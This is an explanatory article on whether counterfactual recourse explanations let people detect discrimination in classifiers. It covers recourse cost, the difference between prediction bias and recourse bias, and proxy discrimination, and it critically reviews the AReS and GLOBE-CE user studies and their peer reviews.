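# Detecting discrimination in a classifier from counterfactual recourse explanations: what user studies have found

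## Recourse explanations and the kinds of discrimination they could show

A bank turns down a loan applicant and tells her that she would have got the loan with an annual income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. The decision came from a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, here approval and refusal, using features such as income, debt and savings. The bank gave her a counterfactual explanation, which states how an input would have to differ for the classifier to decide otherwise. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) used this income example to argue that organisations should explain individual automated decisions this way, because applicants can act on or contest such an explanation without understanding how the model works internally.

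A recourse explanation is a counterfactual explanation limited to changes the person could make, so it can serve as advice. Saying that the classifier would have approved a loan applicant had she been ten years younger doesn't qualify, even if true, because she can't change her age. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) gives the example of someone who can obtain credit in any of three ways: by going from five credit cards to three, by cutting a debt of $3,250 to $1,000, or by opening both a savings account and a retirement account. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes explaining what profile would have got the loan from advising what actions would have produced that profile. Such advice requires some knowledge of how the features affect one another in the world.

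Recourse advice is meant for one person at a time, but some researchers also want to use it to detect discrimination. A reader who compares the advice for women with the advice for men, or the advice for different ethnic groups, may notice that the classifier discriminates. Only two user studies have tested this directly, and both were small. One accompanied AReS, a 2020 method that condenses the advice for whole groups into a few rules, and the other accompanied GLOBE-CE, a 2023 follow-up. How much a reader could detect this way depends on which kinds of discrimination affect recourse.

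### Recourse cost and the gap between groups

The recourse cost of a rejected applicant is the smallest cost of any change that flips the decision. Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, write it as

$$r(x) = \min_{x' :\, h(x')=1} d(x, x')$$

where $x$ is the applicant's list of features, $h$ is the classifier (1 for approval, −1 for refusal) and $d$ measures the effort of getting from $x$ to $x'$. A group's recourse cost is the average of $r$ over its rejected members. Recourse bias is a difference between two groups' averages. Approved applicants do not enter into it at all.

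Suppose a classifier approves five of ten applicants in group A and five of ten in group B. Each rejected applicant in A would need to change one feature to be approved, for example by paying off a credit card, while each rejected applicant in B would need to change two. If the burden of recourse is measured by the number of features changed, it is twice as high in B. Comparing approval rates would not reveal this difference, because both are 50 percent.

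Counting features is a crude way to measure effort. For audits, Ustun and colleagues propose the largest percentile shift, which is how far a person must move in the population's ranking on the feature that has to move most. Suppose the single change in A is a rise of 40 percentiles in income, and the two changes in B are 10 percentiles each. The effort is then 0.40 in A and 0.10 in B, so the disadvantage moves from B to A even though the classifier is the same. Choosing a measure of effort to show people therefore involves judging which changes are hard.

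One might want to equalise something other than cost across groups. In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) also ask whether groups have a similar number of workable options. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) replaces costs with probabilities, requiring that groups have the same opportunities to reach each outcome.

Early work on the recourse gap aimed to remove it rather than show it to people. Gupta and colleagues give the example of two small-business owners from different demographic groups who are refused by a lender. The lender advises one to double their net worth and the other to take an inexpensive course in money management. To prevent such outcomes, they added a penalty on the recourse gap to the training of a support vector machine, a standard classifier that places a boundary between two classes. Because moving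 the boundary changes who gets rejected, they retrained in rounds, each time recomputing the gap for the people rejected in the previous round. On four datasets (three on credit, one on reoffending), the average gap shrank by 51 to 100 percent in the training data, and accuracy fell by no more than about one percentage point. On data held back from training, the gap shrank by only 0 to 55 percent. A recourse gap measured on one sample of people may therefore be a poor guide to the gap in another.

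Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020) objected to this distance measure in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* because it treats each feature as if a person could change it without affecting the others. A rise in income, for example, will usually raise savings too, so the person may have less to do than the distance suggests. In their simulations, a small gap between groups in distance did not reliably accompany a small gap in the effort required once such effects were counted, or vice versa.

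### Prediction bias is a separate matter

Prediction bias means worse decisions for one group than for another, or decision rules that treat one group more harshly. A recourse gap can exist without it, though according to von Kügelgen and colleagues researchers had typically treated the gap as a symptom of such bias. They show this with a small example. Income follows a bell curve centred on zero in both groups, but the curve is twice as wide in one of them. The classifier approves everyone above zero, which is half of each group and exactly the people who should be approved, so it makes no errors. Yet the rejected people in the wide group are further below the threshold. Their average shortfall, calculated from the bell curve, is about 1.6 units of income, against 0.8 in the narrow group.

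Equal recourse also doesn't imply equal approval rates. Suppose the classifier rejects two of ten people in group A and eight of ten in group B, and each rejected person needs a single change to be approved. Rejected people in both groups then need the same number of changes on average, but the approval rates are 80 percent for group A and 20 percent for group B. One group can even have the lower approval rate while the other has the more difficult recourse, as in an example from the GLOBE-CE paper.

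This makes a recourse gap hard to interpret even when a reader sees it clearly. In the example of one change against two, the classifier might apply the same rule to everyone, with the rejected members of B further from meeting it. Or it might require B to meet two conditions and A only one, and approve equal shares of both groups because B's applicants happened to be stronger. Only the second is prediction bias, in the sense of a harsher rule, but approval rates and the average number of changes needed are the same in both cases. Rules that differ despite equal outcomes have also been found in practice. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) compared the weight that models place on each feature for a person and for that person's counterfactual counterpart. It found substantial differences in models that met outcome-based fairness standards, on datasets including German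 credit data and US mortgage data. The study measured these differences computationally and did not test whether a person would notice them.

### Direct use of a protected attribute, and use of a proxy

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that law or ethics forbids as a basis for unequal treatment. A classifier can use one directly. Under the usual formal test, given by Sonna and Grastien (2025) in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, a decision is biased if changing only the protected attribute would change the outcome. A classifier can also discriminate through a proxy, a permitted feature that correlates with the protected attribute.

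Their illustration of the proxy case is an applicant named Yahya, whom a credit model rates a good risk. The explanation he receives lists features that together suffice for the decision, among them that he is single and wants the loan for a car. His sex does not appear. In the data behind the example, however, there are no single women who want a car loan, so the explanation fits only men. Yahya could read it with great care and find nothing wrong, because the fault lies in a fact about other applicants. (His is an explanation by sufficient reasons, a different type from a counterfactual, but a reader of recourse advice has the same difficulty.)

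Removing the protected attribute from a classifier's inputs prevents its direct use, but the classifier can still use proxies. Ustun and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 German credit records without the applicants' sex, then compared men and women with the same actual repayment outcome and similar predicted risk. Recourse could still be harder for one sex than the other. In one matched pair they report, the woman could get approval by cutting her loan from $7,432 to $3,684, shortening it from 36 months to 25 and finding a guarantor. The man could get approval by cutting his from $15,857 to $7,968, shortening it from 36 months to 32, and finding a guarantor and a job. Both would also have to make other changes. It is not obvious which of them has the harder task, even though the researchers had set up the comparison to be informative.

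### What one applicant's advice leaves out

Applicants cannot change their race or sex to get a loan, so a method for producing recourse advice excludes these attributes from the start. This makes the advice usable, but it also removes the most direct sign of discrimination that ordinary applicants could see.

Recourse advice can hide discrimination that other counterfactuals reveal, as an experiment by Wachter and colleagues illustrates. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, using a dataset on which models tend to learn a bias against black students. They then searched for the smallest changes that would bring each student's prediction to the average, allowing race to vary. The changes for black students included changing their race to white, while white students' race stayed the same. One black student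 with an exam score of 28 would have reached the average with a score of 33.4, a marginally better grade record and a different race. Recourse advice cannot include a change of race, so the other features must make up the difference, and the student would presumably hear only that a still higher exam score was necessary. The discrimination remains in the extra improvement required, but the student would need to know what a white student had to do in order to recognise it.

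A counterfactual that mentions race is therefore evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that omits race doesn't show whether it did. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual covers only some of the facts on which a decision depends. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) argues that a counterfactual can be true and still mislead, because what it omits may be the unfair part. A longer list of options helps somewhat, although few lenders are likely to send a list like the one Ustun and colleagues imagine. In their example, a person learns of sixteen ways to get approval, fifteen of them open to legal challenge, and they suggest that the model itself might then be open to challenge.

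Comparing two applicants' explanations is only slightly more informative than reading one. Ezzeddine and colleagues describe two people with similar finances whom a lender has refused. One is told that a salary higher by 10,000 would get the loan approved. The other is told that a co-signer and a better credit score would, with no mention of salary. Ezzeddine and colleagues treat this difference as a sign of bias, but they also note that the method that generates the advice can introduce unfairness separately from the classifier. When several changes are about equally small, the method has to pick one, and it may pick differently for two people whom the classifier treats alike.

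### Flipping the protected attribute

A counterfactual can test for direct discrimination by changing only the applicant's sex, from female to male, and checking whether the decision changes. If it does, the classifier has used sex directly, and a single case is enough to show this. This test for direct discrimination is hard to improve on, but it differs from recourse because it gives the applicant nothing to do and changes the one feature that recourse advice must not suggest changing. A study finding that people recognise bias from counterfactuals of this kind is therefore only indirect evidence about recourse.

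Flipping the protected attribute does not detect discrimination through proxies. A model that never receives the applicant's sex will always pass, including the German credit model whose recourse costs differed between men and women. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) proposed a more demanding test, which requires that the decision stay the same if the person had belonged to another group and everything affected by that membership, such as schooling, occupation and income, had changed too. This test can detect proxies, but it needs a causal model of how group membership affects a person's life. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, doubt that such a model usually makes sense, since social categories such as race mostly cannot be varied while the rest of a person is held fixed. Their objection has most force against the more demanding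 test. The flip only changes one entry in a row of data, which is well defined whatever race turns out to be, though it tests the classifier and reveals little about society.

Comparing groups' average recourse costs can also miss discrimination, however clearly the costs are presented. Von Kügelgen and colleagues construct a case in which a hidden coin toss determines each person's only feature, with opposite effects in the two groups. Half of each group is approved and average recourse costs are equal, but every individual would have received the opposite decision as a member of the other group.

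### Three kinds of reader

Apart from the group averages, the explanations so far are individual explanations, which each concern one decision. A group explanation covers many decisions. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) describes several ways to build one from counterfactuals, such as averaging the effort recourse takes in each group or counting how often each feature has to change in one group compared with the other. A recourse summary, which AReS and GLOBE-CE produce, is a short set of rules that gives advice for whole groups. Which of these explanations a person sees depends on their role.

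The affected person sees one decision and often gets no recourse advice. US law has for decades required lenders to give "principal reasons" for refusing credit, partly to reveal the influence of protected characteristics. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a right to explanation in high-risk areas. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, report that companies typically comply by listing the features that contributed most to the prediction. In one of their examples, the four listed features, including age, were either impossible to change or would have made no difference if changed. Changing either of two unlisted features could have secured approval. A letter that lists age at least suggests to the applicant that a protected characteristic may have affected the decision. Recourse advice would be far more useful to the applicant but would leave out age.

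A decision-maker, such as a loan officer who receives the model's recommendation and keeps the final say, reads explanations one at a time. Over months, the officer might form an impression that the model requires more of some applicants than of others. But the officer would have to compare, from memory, people who differ in many other ways, and may see the advice only for the applicants they handle. Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, suggest that counterfactuals could have exposed the bias against women in Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool if words associated with women had appeared in them repeatedly. Someone would have had to notice the repetition, and the explanations would have had to include those words.

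Auditors are in the best position to detect discrimination because they have access to the classifier and a sample of the population. They can compute each group's approval rate and how much its rejected members must change to be approved, and they can test the effect of changing any protected attribute the model uses. As an example, Ustun and colleagues trained one credit model on people of all ages and another only on people 35 and over, and set both to approve 10 percent of applicants. The median young adult had to move 14 percentiles on some feature to be approved by the first model, and 66 percentiles to be approved by the second.

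An auditor who can calculate those two numbers does not need to spot the problem in a list of rules, and Wachter and colleagues expected large-scale statistics to be better than explanations of individual decisions at uncovering systematic bias. A recourse summary might add a description of which group is worse off and what the classifier requires of that group but not of others. It might also let people who cannot run the calculation, such as a manager or a regulator without technical staff, detect a bias themselves instead of relying on someone else's word.

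## The 2020 study of group recourse summaries

Before using a credit model, a bank may want to know whether foreign workers would have to do more than other applicants to be approved. Explanations written for individual applicants are of little help, because someone would have to read and tally hundreds of them. In *Interpretable and Interactive Summaries of Actionable Recourses*, Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020) proposed a method for producing recourse summaries instead, called AReS (Actionable Recourse Summaries). They ran user studies to test whether people could tell from the summaries that a model was biased.

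### How AReS builds a summary

An AReS summary has two levels. Outer rules name groups, such as Caucasian defendants or men who are foreign workers. Under each outer rule come inner rules in if-then form. The "if" part describes a rejected person's present situation, and the "then" part describes a situation that would get them a favourable decision. Both parts mention the same features, and at least one value has to differ. This pair comes from the bail model in the main user study:

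| Outer rule | Inner rule: if | Inner rule: then |
|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | not married, no property, no job | not married, no property, has a job |
| Not Caucasian | not married, no property, no job | not married, has property, has a job |

A Caucasian defendant in this situation needs to find a job, while anyone else in the same situation needs to find a job and acquire property.

Users can choose the features that define the groups. For example, a loan manager who wants to know how the classifier treats foreign workers can enter that feature, and AReS then builds the outer rules from it alone. If the user enters no features, AReS picks the groups. When a reviewer questioned the choice of two levels, the researchers replied that people in preliminary studies could easily distinguish the groups from the advice with two levels, but had difficulty with one level or more than two.

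To find the rules, AReS only has to submit cases to the classifier and see the decisions. In *Global Counterfactual Explanations*, Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2022) reimplemented the method and divided its search into three stages. AReS first collects combinations of feature values that are common in the data and joins them in threes: a group, a present situation and a changed situation. It then tests the valid triples on the rejected people. Finally it selects a small set of triples, $R$, that makes the following quantity as large as it can:

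$$\lambda_2\,\text{cover}(R) - \lambda_1\,\text{incorrect}(R) - \lambda_3\,\text{featurecost}(R) - \lambda_4\,\text{featurechange}(R)$$

Here $\text{cover}(R)$ is the number of rejected people to whom at least one rule applies, and $\text{incorrect}(R)$ is the number of cases in which following a rule would leave the person rejected. $\text{featurecost}(R)$ adds up how hard it is to change the features that the rules change, and $\text{featurechange}(R)$ adds up how far the rules change them. The weights $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_4$ determine how much each term matters. The published formula also contains constants that keep every term positive but don't affect which set scores highest. Length has fixed limits instead of a weight. In the experiments, a summary could have at most 20 rules and 10 groups, and a rule's group description and "if" part could have at most 7 conditions combined.

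A rule can apply to people without helping them, so a more useful figure is the share of rejected people for whom the advice works, which Rawal and Lakkaraju call recourse accuracy.

The formula counts wrong advice by person, so mistakes about a small group reduce the score very little. To set the weights, the researchers lowered them step by step until the summary failed one of several checks on a small validation sample. One check was that no more than 15 percent of rejected people should get wrong advice, so a group that makes up a tenth of the rejected people could, in principle, get only wrong advice without the summary failing that check. The formula counts the difficulty of the recommended changes by rule instead of by person. A rule that fits five people therefore adds as much to the total as an equally demanding rule that fits five thousand, and a reader of the finished summary sees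 no difference between them.

It is awkward to put a number on how hard a feature is to change, so AReS can learn these numbers from people's judgements about pairs of features. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise comparisons into scores. If $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of feature $i$, the probability that someone judges $i$ harder to change than $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}$$

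For example, if experts judge income harder to change than the number of bank accounts 73 percent of the time, income scores one point higher. The published benchmark tests used randomly generated comparisons instead of experts' judgements. For the hand-built model in the main user study, the researchers set every feature's cost to 1.

Finding the best possible set of rules would take too long, so AReS uses an approximate search that is guaranteed to reach at least $1/(k + 2 + 1/k + \delta)$ of the best possible score, where $k$ is the number of limits on length and $\delta$ is a small positive number. With three limits, this fraction is just under 19 percent. Rawal and Lakkaraju use the guarantee to derive an upper bound on the share of rejected people who get wrong advice, assuming that the classifier leaves everyone some way to a favourable decision. The bound is one minus the guaranteed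 fraction, or about 81 percent, which is too loose to be as informative as the test results.

Coverage was often high in those tests. For a small neural network, the advice worked for 99 percent of rejected people in a dataset on reoffending, 97 percent in one on bail and 78 percent in the German credit data. For a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, it worked for 97 percent in the bail data but only 40 percent in the credit data. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers evaluated each summary on the same half of the data they had used to build it.

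Numerical features are a further problem for AReS, which sorts a feature such as income into bins before it looks for common combinations. According to Ley and colleagues, the advice becomes unrealistic with too few bins, and the search takes too long with too many. Their faster version took five minutes to reach levels of coverage that took the original 45 minutes on the German credit data and over 18 hours on home-equity credit applications, a dataset with only numerical features. In *GLOBE-CE*, Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023) report that when they later ran the original for just under three hours on the home-equity data, its summaries covered between 2 and 5 percent of rejected people, depending on the classifier. AReS summaries can therefore range from a near-perfect account of the available recourse to one that leaves out almost everybody.

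### The main study and its two extensions

Rawal and Lakkaraju recruited 21 people for an online study. They wrote a small set of rules by hand, in the form of an AReS summary, and used these rules as the classifier. Two rules applied to Caucasian defendants and two to everyone else. The table above shows one rule from each group. The other two cover defendants who use drugs, are not at school and do not pay rent. A Caucasian defendant in that situation has to give up drugs, while anyone else has to give up drugs and start paying rent. Under the four rules, every rejected Caucasian defendant must change one feature, and every other rejected defendant must change two.

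This is an unusually clear case of discrimination. The model uses race directly, and the group with the harsher rules also has the higher recourse cost, which is not always true. An unmarried defendant with a job but no property would get a favourable decision if Caucasian and an unfavourable one otherwise, so an auditor could have found the bias by changing the race in one such record.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see either the AReS summary, customised to show advice by race, or advice from a comparison method called AR-LIME, which the researchers had averaged within groups. Everyone first got a short tutorial on recourse and their assigned method. Participants then said whether they thought, based on the recourses shown, that the model was biased against a particular racial subgroup, answering "yes", "no" or "hard to determine". Those who answered "yes" described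 the bias in plain English. Two evaluators independently marked each description right or wrong, and the researchers dropped one participant's response because the evaluators disagreed.

That left ten people in each group. With AReS, 90 percent detected the bias and 70 percent described it correctly. (The paper's wording is ambiguous, but the 70 percent is presumably of all ten people, since no whole number out of the nine who detected the bias comes to 70 percent.) With the averaged advice, 20 percent detected the bias and nobody described it correctly. The other 80 percent answered "hard to determine" rather than concluding that the model was fair.

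A further 36 people took part in similar studies of two more conventional classifiers. One was a neural network with three layers. The other was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to arrive at a probability. The researchers introduced racial biases into both by trial and error. The results of all three comparisons were as follows:

| Classifier | Display | Detected the bias | Described it correctly |
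|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built rules | AReS | 90% | 70% |
| Hand-built rules | Averaged AR-LIME | 20% | 0% |
| Neural network | AReS | 88.9% | 55.6% |
| Neural network | Averaged AR-LIME | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| Logistic regression | AReS | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| Logistic regression | Averaged AR-LIME | 88.9% | 44.4% |

Rawal and Lakkaraju do not say how they divided the 36 participants. All the percentages are multiples of one ninth, which fits either four groups of nine or two groups of eighteen in which everyone judged both classifiers. With groups of nine, the largest differences would be four people. The difference in descriptions for the logistic regression would be two people, which could easily be chance.

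### A correct table against a wrong one

The main study's comparison used an averaged version of AR-LIME, which combines two methods. AR, the recourse method of Ustun and colleagues, searches the permitted changes for the easiest one that flips a decision. It works only for linear classifiers, such as logistic regression. LIME, a common explanation method, approximates a more complicated classifier with a linear one for cases similar to one person's. AR-LIME runs the AR search on that approximation, so its advice may fail on the original classifier if the approximation is poor. In Rawal and Lakkaraju's benchmark tests, AR-LIME's advice worked for 92 percent of the people whom a neural network rejected in the bail data, but for only 10 percent in the credit data.

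AR-LIME gives advice to individuals. No other method for producing group summaries of recourse existed, so the researchers averaged this advice within each racial group, citing Ustun and colleagues for the idea. But when Ustun and colleagues compared men and women, they compared the distribution of recourse costs in each group and the options of two similar individuals, rather than averaging advice.

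Suppose that half of the rejected defendants who are not Caucasian need property and a job, while the other half need to give up drugs and start paying rent. Averaging their advice gives half of each of these four changes, which no defendant needs or could follow. Rounding that average to make a rule would give either four changes or none. But the average number of changes would still be two, compared with one for Caucasian defendants. Averaging the number of changes would therefore have preserved the bias that the study asked people to find, provided that the individual advice was right.

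Rawal and Lakkaraju do not print the averages that participants saw, but they state in their appendix that the averaging produced incorrect and misleading summaries, and that this affected the answers. They also report that AReS recovered the hand-built model exactly, so its advice worked for every rejected person. One group of participants therefore read an exact description of the classifier, while the other read an inaccurate one. Eight of the ten people given the inaccurate description answered "hard to determine", which was sensible given what they had read. The gap between 90 and 20 percent shows that people detect a bias more often when the summary they are given shows it. It doesn't show that people read rules about groups better than other kinds of summary, because the study did not include another accurate summary, such as the average number of changes for each race.

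The AReS group's results are still informative on their own. Nine of the ten participants noticed that one race had to change twice as many features, and seven could explain it correctly. The conditions were very favourable. The summary had four rules, sorted by race, and the question mentioned race. The "if" parts were identical for both races, so participants could compare the rules line by line. The study had no unbiased model, so "yes" was the right answer for everyone. Under these conditions, it is a little surprising that three participants could not describe the difference correctly.

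Summaries of real classifiers are harder to read. The appendix shows one that AReS produced for a neural network trained on credit data, with two rules for each of three groups:

| Group | Advice in one rule | Advice in the other rule |
|---|---|---|
| Men who are not foreign workers | clear critical loans | clear critical loans and find a guarantor |
| Men who are foreign workers | get a skilled job and stay at least four years | find a job, a guarantor and a co-applicant |
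| Women | get married and own a house | find a co-applicant |

Foreign men seem worse off than other men by number of changes, since their two rules require two and three changes while the other men's require one and two. Women's rules also require one and two changes. Whether women or non-foreign men are worse off on average depends on how many people each rule fits, which the summary doesn't include. It also depends on whether getting married counts as a change like any other or as one that nobody should have to make for a loan. Neither difficulty arose in the hand-built bail model, because both rules for a group required the same number of changes.

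The summary that participants read in the main study was also short. *FACEGroup* (2024), which still used AReS as a state-of-the-art baseline, reports that AReS generated between 3 and 20 rules, and the study's summary was near the bottom of that range. In Rawal and Lakkaraju's benchmark tests, coverage kept rising until the summary had about 10 to 15 rules. They considered that length manageable for human readers, but one reviewer doubted this, citing the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind.

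### The reviewers' objections and the replies

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (2020), published the paper's reviews. The first reviewer was not sure that the comparison was fair, because the bias in the hand-built model closely mirrored the kind of two-level explanation that AReS produces. The reviewer also thought it unclear whether, or by how much, summaries were preferable to aggregates of individual recourse.

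In reply, the researchers reported the studies with the neural network and the logistic regression, which they said they had left out for lack of space. These studies partly answer the objection, because neither classifier is a list of rules and so AReS had no ready-made summary to recover. People who saw its output detected the bias about as often as in the main study, though they described the neural network's bias correctly less often, at 56 percent compared with 70 percent. The high detection rate is therefore not due only to the form of the hand-built model.

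The extra studies also weaken the case for AReS over the averages. With the logistic regression, detection was 88.9 percent for both methods, although AReS led to more correct descriptions (66.7 percent against 44.4). This is the closest to a fair comparison, because a logistic regression is already linear, which leaves much less room for error in LIME's linear approximation, and the individual advice that went into the averages was probably sound. Detection with AReS hardly changed from the hand-built rules to the neural network to the logistic regression, while detection with the averages rose from 20 to 44 to 89 percent. This pattern would be expected if the averages differed mainly in accuracy. That explanation is plausible but not established, because the studies had few participants and the researchers do not report how accurate any of the averages were.

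The researchers introduced the biases by trial and error, which creates a further difficulty. They knew exactly what a correct description of the hand-built model had to contain, but a neural network has no such answer written into it. Someone has to establish how the network treats each race before anyone can mark a description right or wrong. The researchers could have done this without AReS, for instance by computing the easiest recourse for a large sample of people. They could also have adjusted the network until its AReS summary looked biased, in which case the bias would again mirror the method's output. The researchers do not say in the paper which kind of check they used, so their reply answers the reviewer's point about the form of the model but leaves open whether they measured the bias independently of AReS.

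The second reviewer found the discussion of discovering bias "a bit tenuous". The method could make a model look biased merely because the groups' data differ, and the reviewer wanted to know whether AReS only tends to indicate bias where there is none or also misses clear cases. The answer would affect how an auditor uses the method. If AReS erred only towards finding bias, an auditor could trust a summary that showed none.

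The researchers replied that AReS is at its core an explanation technique, not designed specifically to detect bias, and that the user study was a "proof-of-concept". This narrows the claim but doesn't answer the question, and testing the three models could not have answered it. All three were biased, so participants had no chance to raise a false alarm. Where AReS recovered the model exactly, the summary had no errors in either direction.

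In their 2023 paper, Ley and colleagues show with diagrams that a summary can suggest a recourse bias where none exists, or hide a real one, if its advice requires more change than necessary or works for only some of the people in a group. If people in two groups each need at least two changes, but the search finds advice with two changes for one group and three for the other, a reader would see a gap that comes only from the search. If the groups really needed two and three changes, and the search found three for both, the reader would see no gap. The AReS researchers' reply to the reviews indicates that AReS does not always find the advice with the lowest cost. Under the cost function of Ustun and colleagues, the AR method's advice had a cost 8 to 10 percent lower. That difference would do little harm to a comparison between groups if it were the same in each, but the reply gives only the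 overall figure.

A third reviewer asked mainly about the randomly generated feature costs and whether rules in a summary could contradict one another. After reading the researchers' reply, this reviewer objected that it had not addressed overclaiming, and made acceptance conditional on a clear section on limitations. In its acceptance note, NeurIPS asked the researchers to highlight the limitations and tone down claims such as "first ever". The final paper still describes AReS as "first ever" in its conclusions, still presents the main study as a clear demonstration that accurate summaries are necessary, and has no section called limitations.

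In the paper's section on broader impact, Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that AReS may report recourse that does not work, either because its settings favour, for example, coverage or readability far above correctness, or because its search is only approximate. They write that such errors may hide a classifier's real biases, especially against groups with few members in the data, and may also produce reports of biases that do not exist. They thus concede the second reviewer's point that errors could go in either direction, but they do not estimate how often each kind occurs. They recommend using AReS to judge whether a model needs closer analysis, and not as concrete evidence that it is unfair.

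They also suggest running the method several times with different settings, and printing next to each rule the share of people for whom its advice works. That share would help readers tell reliable rules from doubtful ones, if readers notice it. The main study could not have tested whether they do, because the share would have been 100 percent for every rule with the hand-built model.

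## The 2023 follow-up: costs, group shares and misleading summaries

An AReS summary leaves out how many people each rule fits, so a reader can misjudge which group is worse off even when every rule is correct. Ley and colleagues tested this in a 2023 user study. In one part, half of the participants read AReS-style rules, and the other half read the same rules with a cost and a share of people beside each. The study accompanied their own method, GLOBE-CE (Global & Efficient Counterfactual Explanations), which calculates those figures.

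### One direction of change for each group

An AReS rule gives the same advice to everyone it applies to. Suppose three rejected applicants need £1,000, £2,000 and £9,000 more income. A rule that advises £2,000 more works for only two of them. A rule that works for all three has to advise £9,000 more, far more than two of them need. GLOBE-CE fixes only the direction of the change, in this case an increase in income, and calculates how large an increase each person needs. All three then get advice that works, and the average increase is £4,000.

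With several features, a direction is a fixed mixture of changes, such as £500 less debt for every £1,000 of extra income. In symbols, the changed applicant is

$$x' = x + k\,\delta$$

where $x$ is the applicant's list of features, $\delta$ is the direction for the whole group and $k$ is the smallest number that flips this applicant's decision. To find $\delta$, GLOBE-CE draws many random directions of equal cost and keeps the one that flips the most decisions. It then tries up to 1,000 values of $k$ for each person. A variant keeps three directions instead of one. To compare men with women, a user runs the search on each group separately. Ley and colleagues recommend trying the same random directions on both, so that luck in the draw doesn't look like a bias.

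Categorical features, such as whether someone has a job, can't change by a fraction, so they need separate treatment. Ley and colleagues proved that when a direction is stretched by $k$, everyone whose category changes ends up in the same category, and that as $k$ grows, people from more starting categories change. GLOBE-CE can therefore print the direction as a list of if-then rules, each with its cost and the share of people it adds. In an example from the German credit data, three rules about the status of a bank account work for 81.2 percent of rejected people at a cost of 1 each. Two more rules, about having a telephone and about employment, raise coverage to 93.9 percent and the average cost to 1.12.

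A change of category always costs 1 in this scheme, as does moving a numerical feature by a tenth of its range.

### A classifier with two opposite biases

The study had 24 participants, all with a background in machine learning and some knowledge of explanation methods. Ley and colleagues divided them at random into two groups of twelve, one for each method, and gave them a short tutorial on recourse cost and recourse bias. Seven people then failed a question that checked whether they had understood the tutorial, three in the AReS group and four in the GLOBE-CE group. The researchers excluded them, along with one more AReS participant to even up the groups, which left eight people in each. Since seven of 24 specialists failed the check straight after a tutorial, managers or regulators without such training would probably find the task harder still.

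Each participant judged two classifiers. They chose one of three answers to say whether they thought there was bias in the recourse rules they saw, then explained their choice in writing.

The first classifier, Black Box 1, was a small decision tree, which reaches a decision through a series of yes-or-no questions. The AReS group saw the first three columns of this table, and the GLOBE-CE group saw all five:

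| Group | Present situation | Advice | Cost | Share of the group's rejected members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | no job, no property | get a job and property | 2 | 90% |
| Men | no healthcare | get healthcare | 1 | 10% |
| Women | no job, no property, no savings | get a job, property and savings | 3 | 10% |
| Women | no healthcare | get healthcare | 1 | 90% |

The rules are harsher for women. The second rule is the same for both sexes, but the first requires savings of women and not of men. Yet few rejected women need the demanding rule, while most rejected men need theirs. The average recourse costs are

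$$\text{men: } 0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 1 = 1.9 \qquad \text{women: } 0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.2$$

The classifier therefore has a prediction bias against women and a recourse bias against men.

The first three columns are not enough to determine the direction of the recourse bias. If a share $m$ of rejected men need two changes, a share $w$ of rejected women need three, and the rest need one, the averages are $1 + m$ for men and $1 + 2w$ for women, so women are worse off whenever $w$ is more than half of $m$. Here, 90 percent of rejected men needed two changes, so women would have been worse off only if more than 45 percent of rejected women needed three. The actual share was 10 percent, so men were worse off on average. A reader who sees no shares might reasonably assume that they are similar for both sexes and wrongly conclude that women are worse off.

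Seven of the eight people in each group said there was a bias. Seven of the GLOBE-CE group described it correctly, and none of the AReS group did.

If the study had counted only "yes" answers, as a measure of detection does, the two displays would have looked equally good. That count would also have hidden a kind of false alarm. Like the 2020 study, this one had no unbiased classifier, but the AReS readers who said "yes" presumably reported a recourse bias against women that did not exist.

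The rules were identical, so the difference in descriptions comes from the two extra columns and is not evidence that GLOBE-CE's search is better. An AReS summary with the same columns would have looked the same, and Rawal and Lakkaraju had already suggested printing a percentage beside each rule. Because only the columns differed, Black Box 1 is a cleaner comparison than any in the 2020 study, where the two displays differed in both form and accuracy. It still only tests whether people can use figures that settle the question once they have them.

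### Were the AReS readers wrong?

By the study's definition they were. The tutorial had explained recourse bias, and the average rejected woman had the cheaper way to approval.

But the question was about bias "in the presented recourse rules", and the rules do treat women more harshly. A woman without a job, property or savings has to acquire all three, while a man in the same position needs only a job and property. Someone who answered that the classifier was biased against women, and pointed to the savings requirement, would have identified its prediction bias. Ley and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that AReS uncovered the biased model but misled users about the recourses. Such an answer would probably have been marked correct in the 2020 study. There, too, one group faced an extra requirement, but that group also had the higher average cost.

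If the AReS readers meant that average costs differed, their mistake was to infer this from a difference in rules. The best answer about recourse bias would have been that the rules alone could not show whether it existed. An auditor looking for discrimination would want to know about the extra requirement for women, but a GLOBE-CE reader would have scored full marks for reporting only that men had the higher average cost.

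Nor is the average over rejected people the only reasonable measure of who is worse off. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, object that it ignores how often each group needs recourse in the first place. They propose multiplying it by the group's rejection rate, which spreads the cost over all applicants:

$$\text{cost per applicant} = \text{average cost among the rejected} \times \text{share rejected}$$

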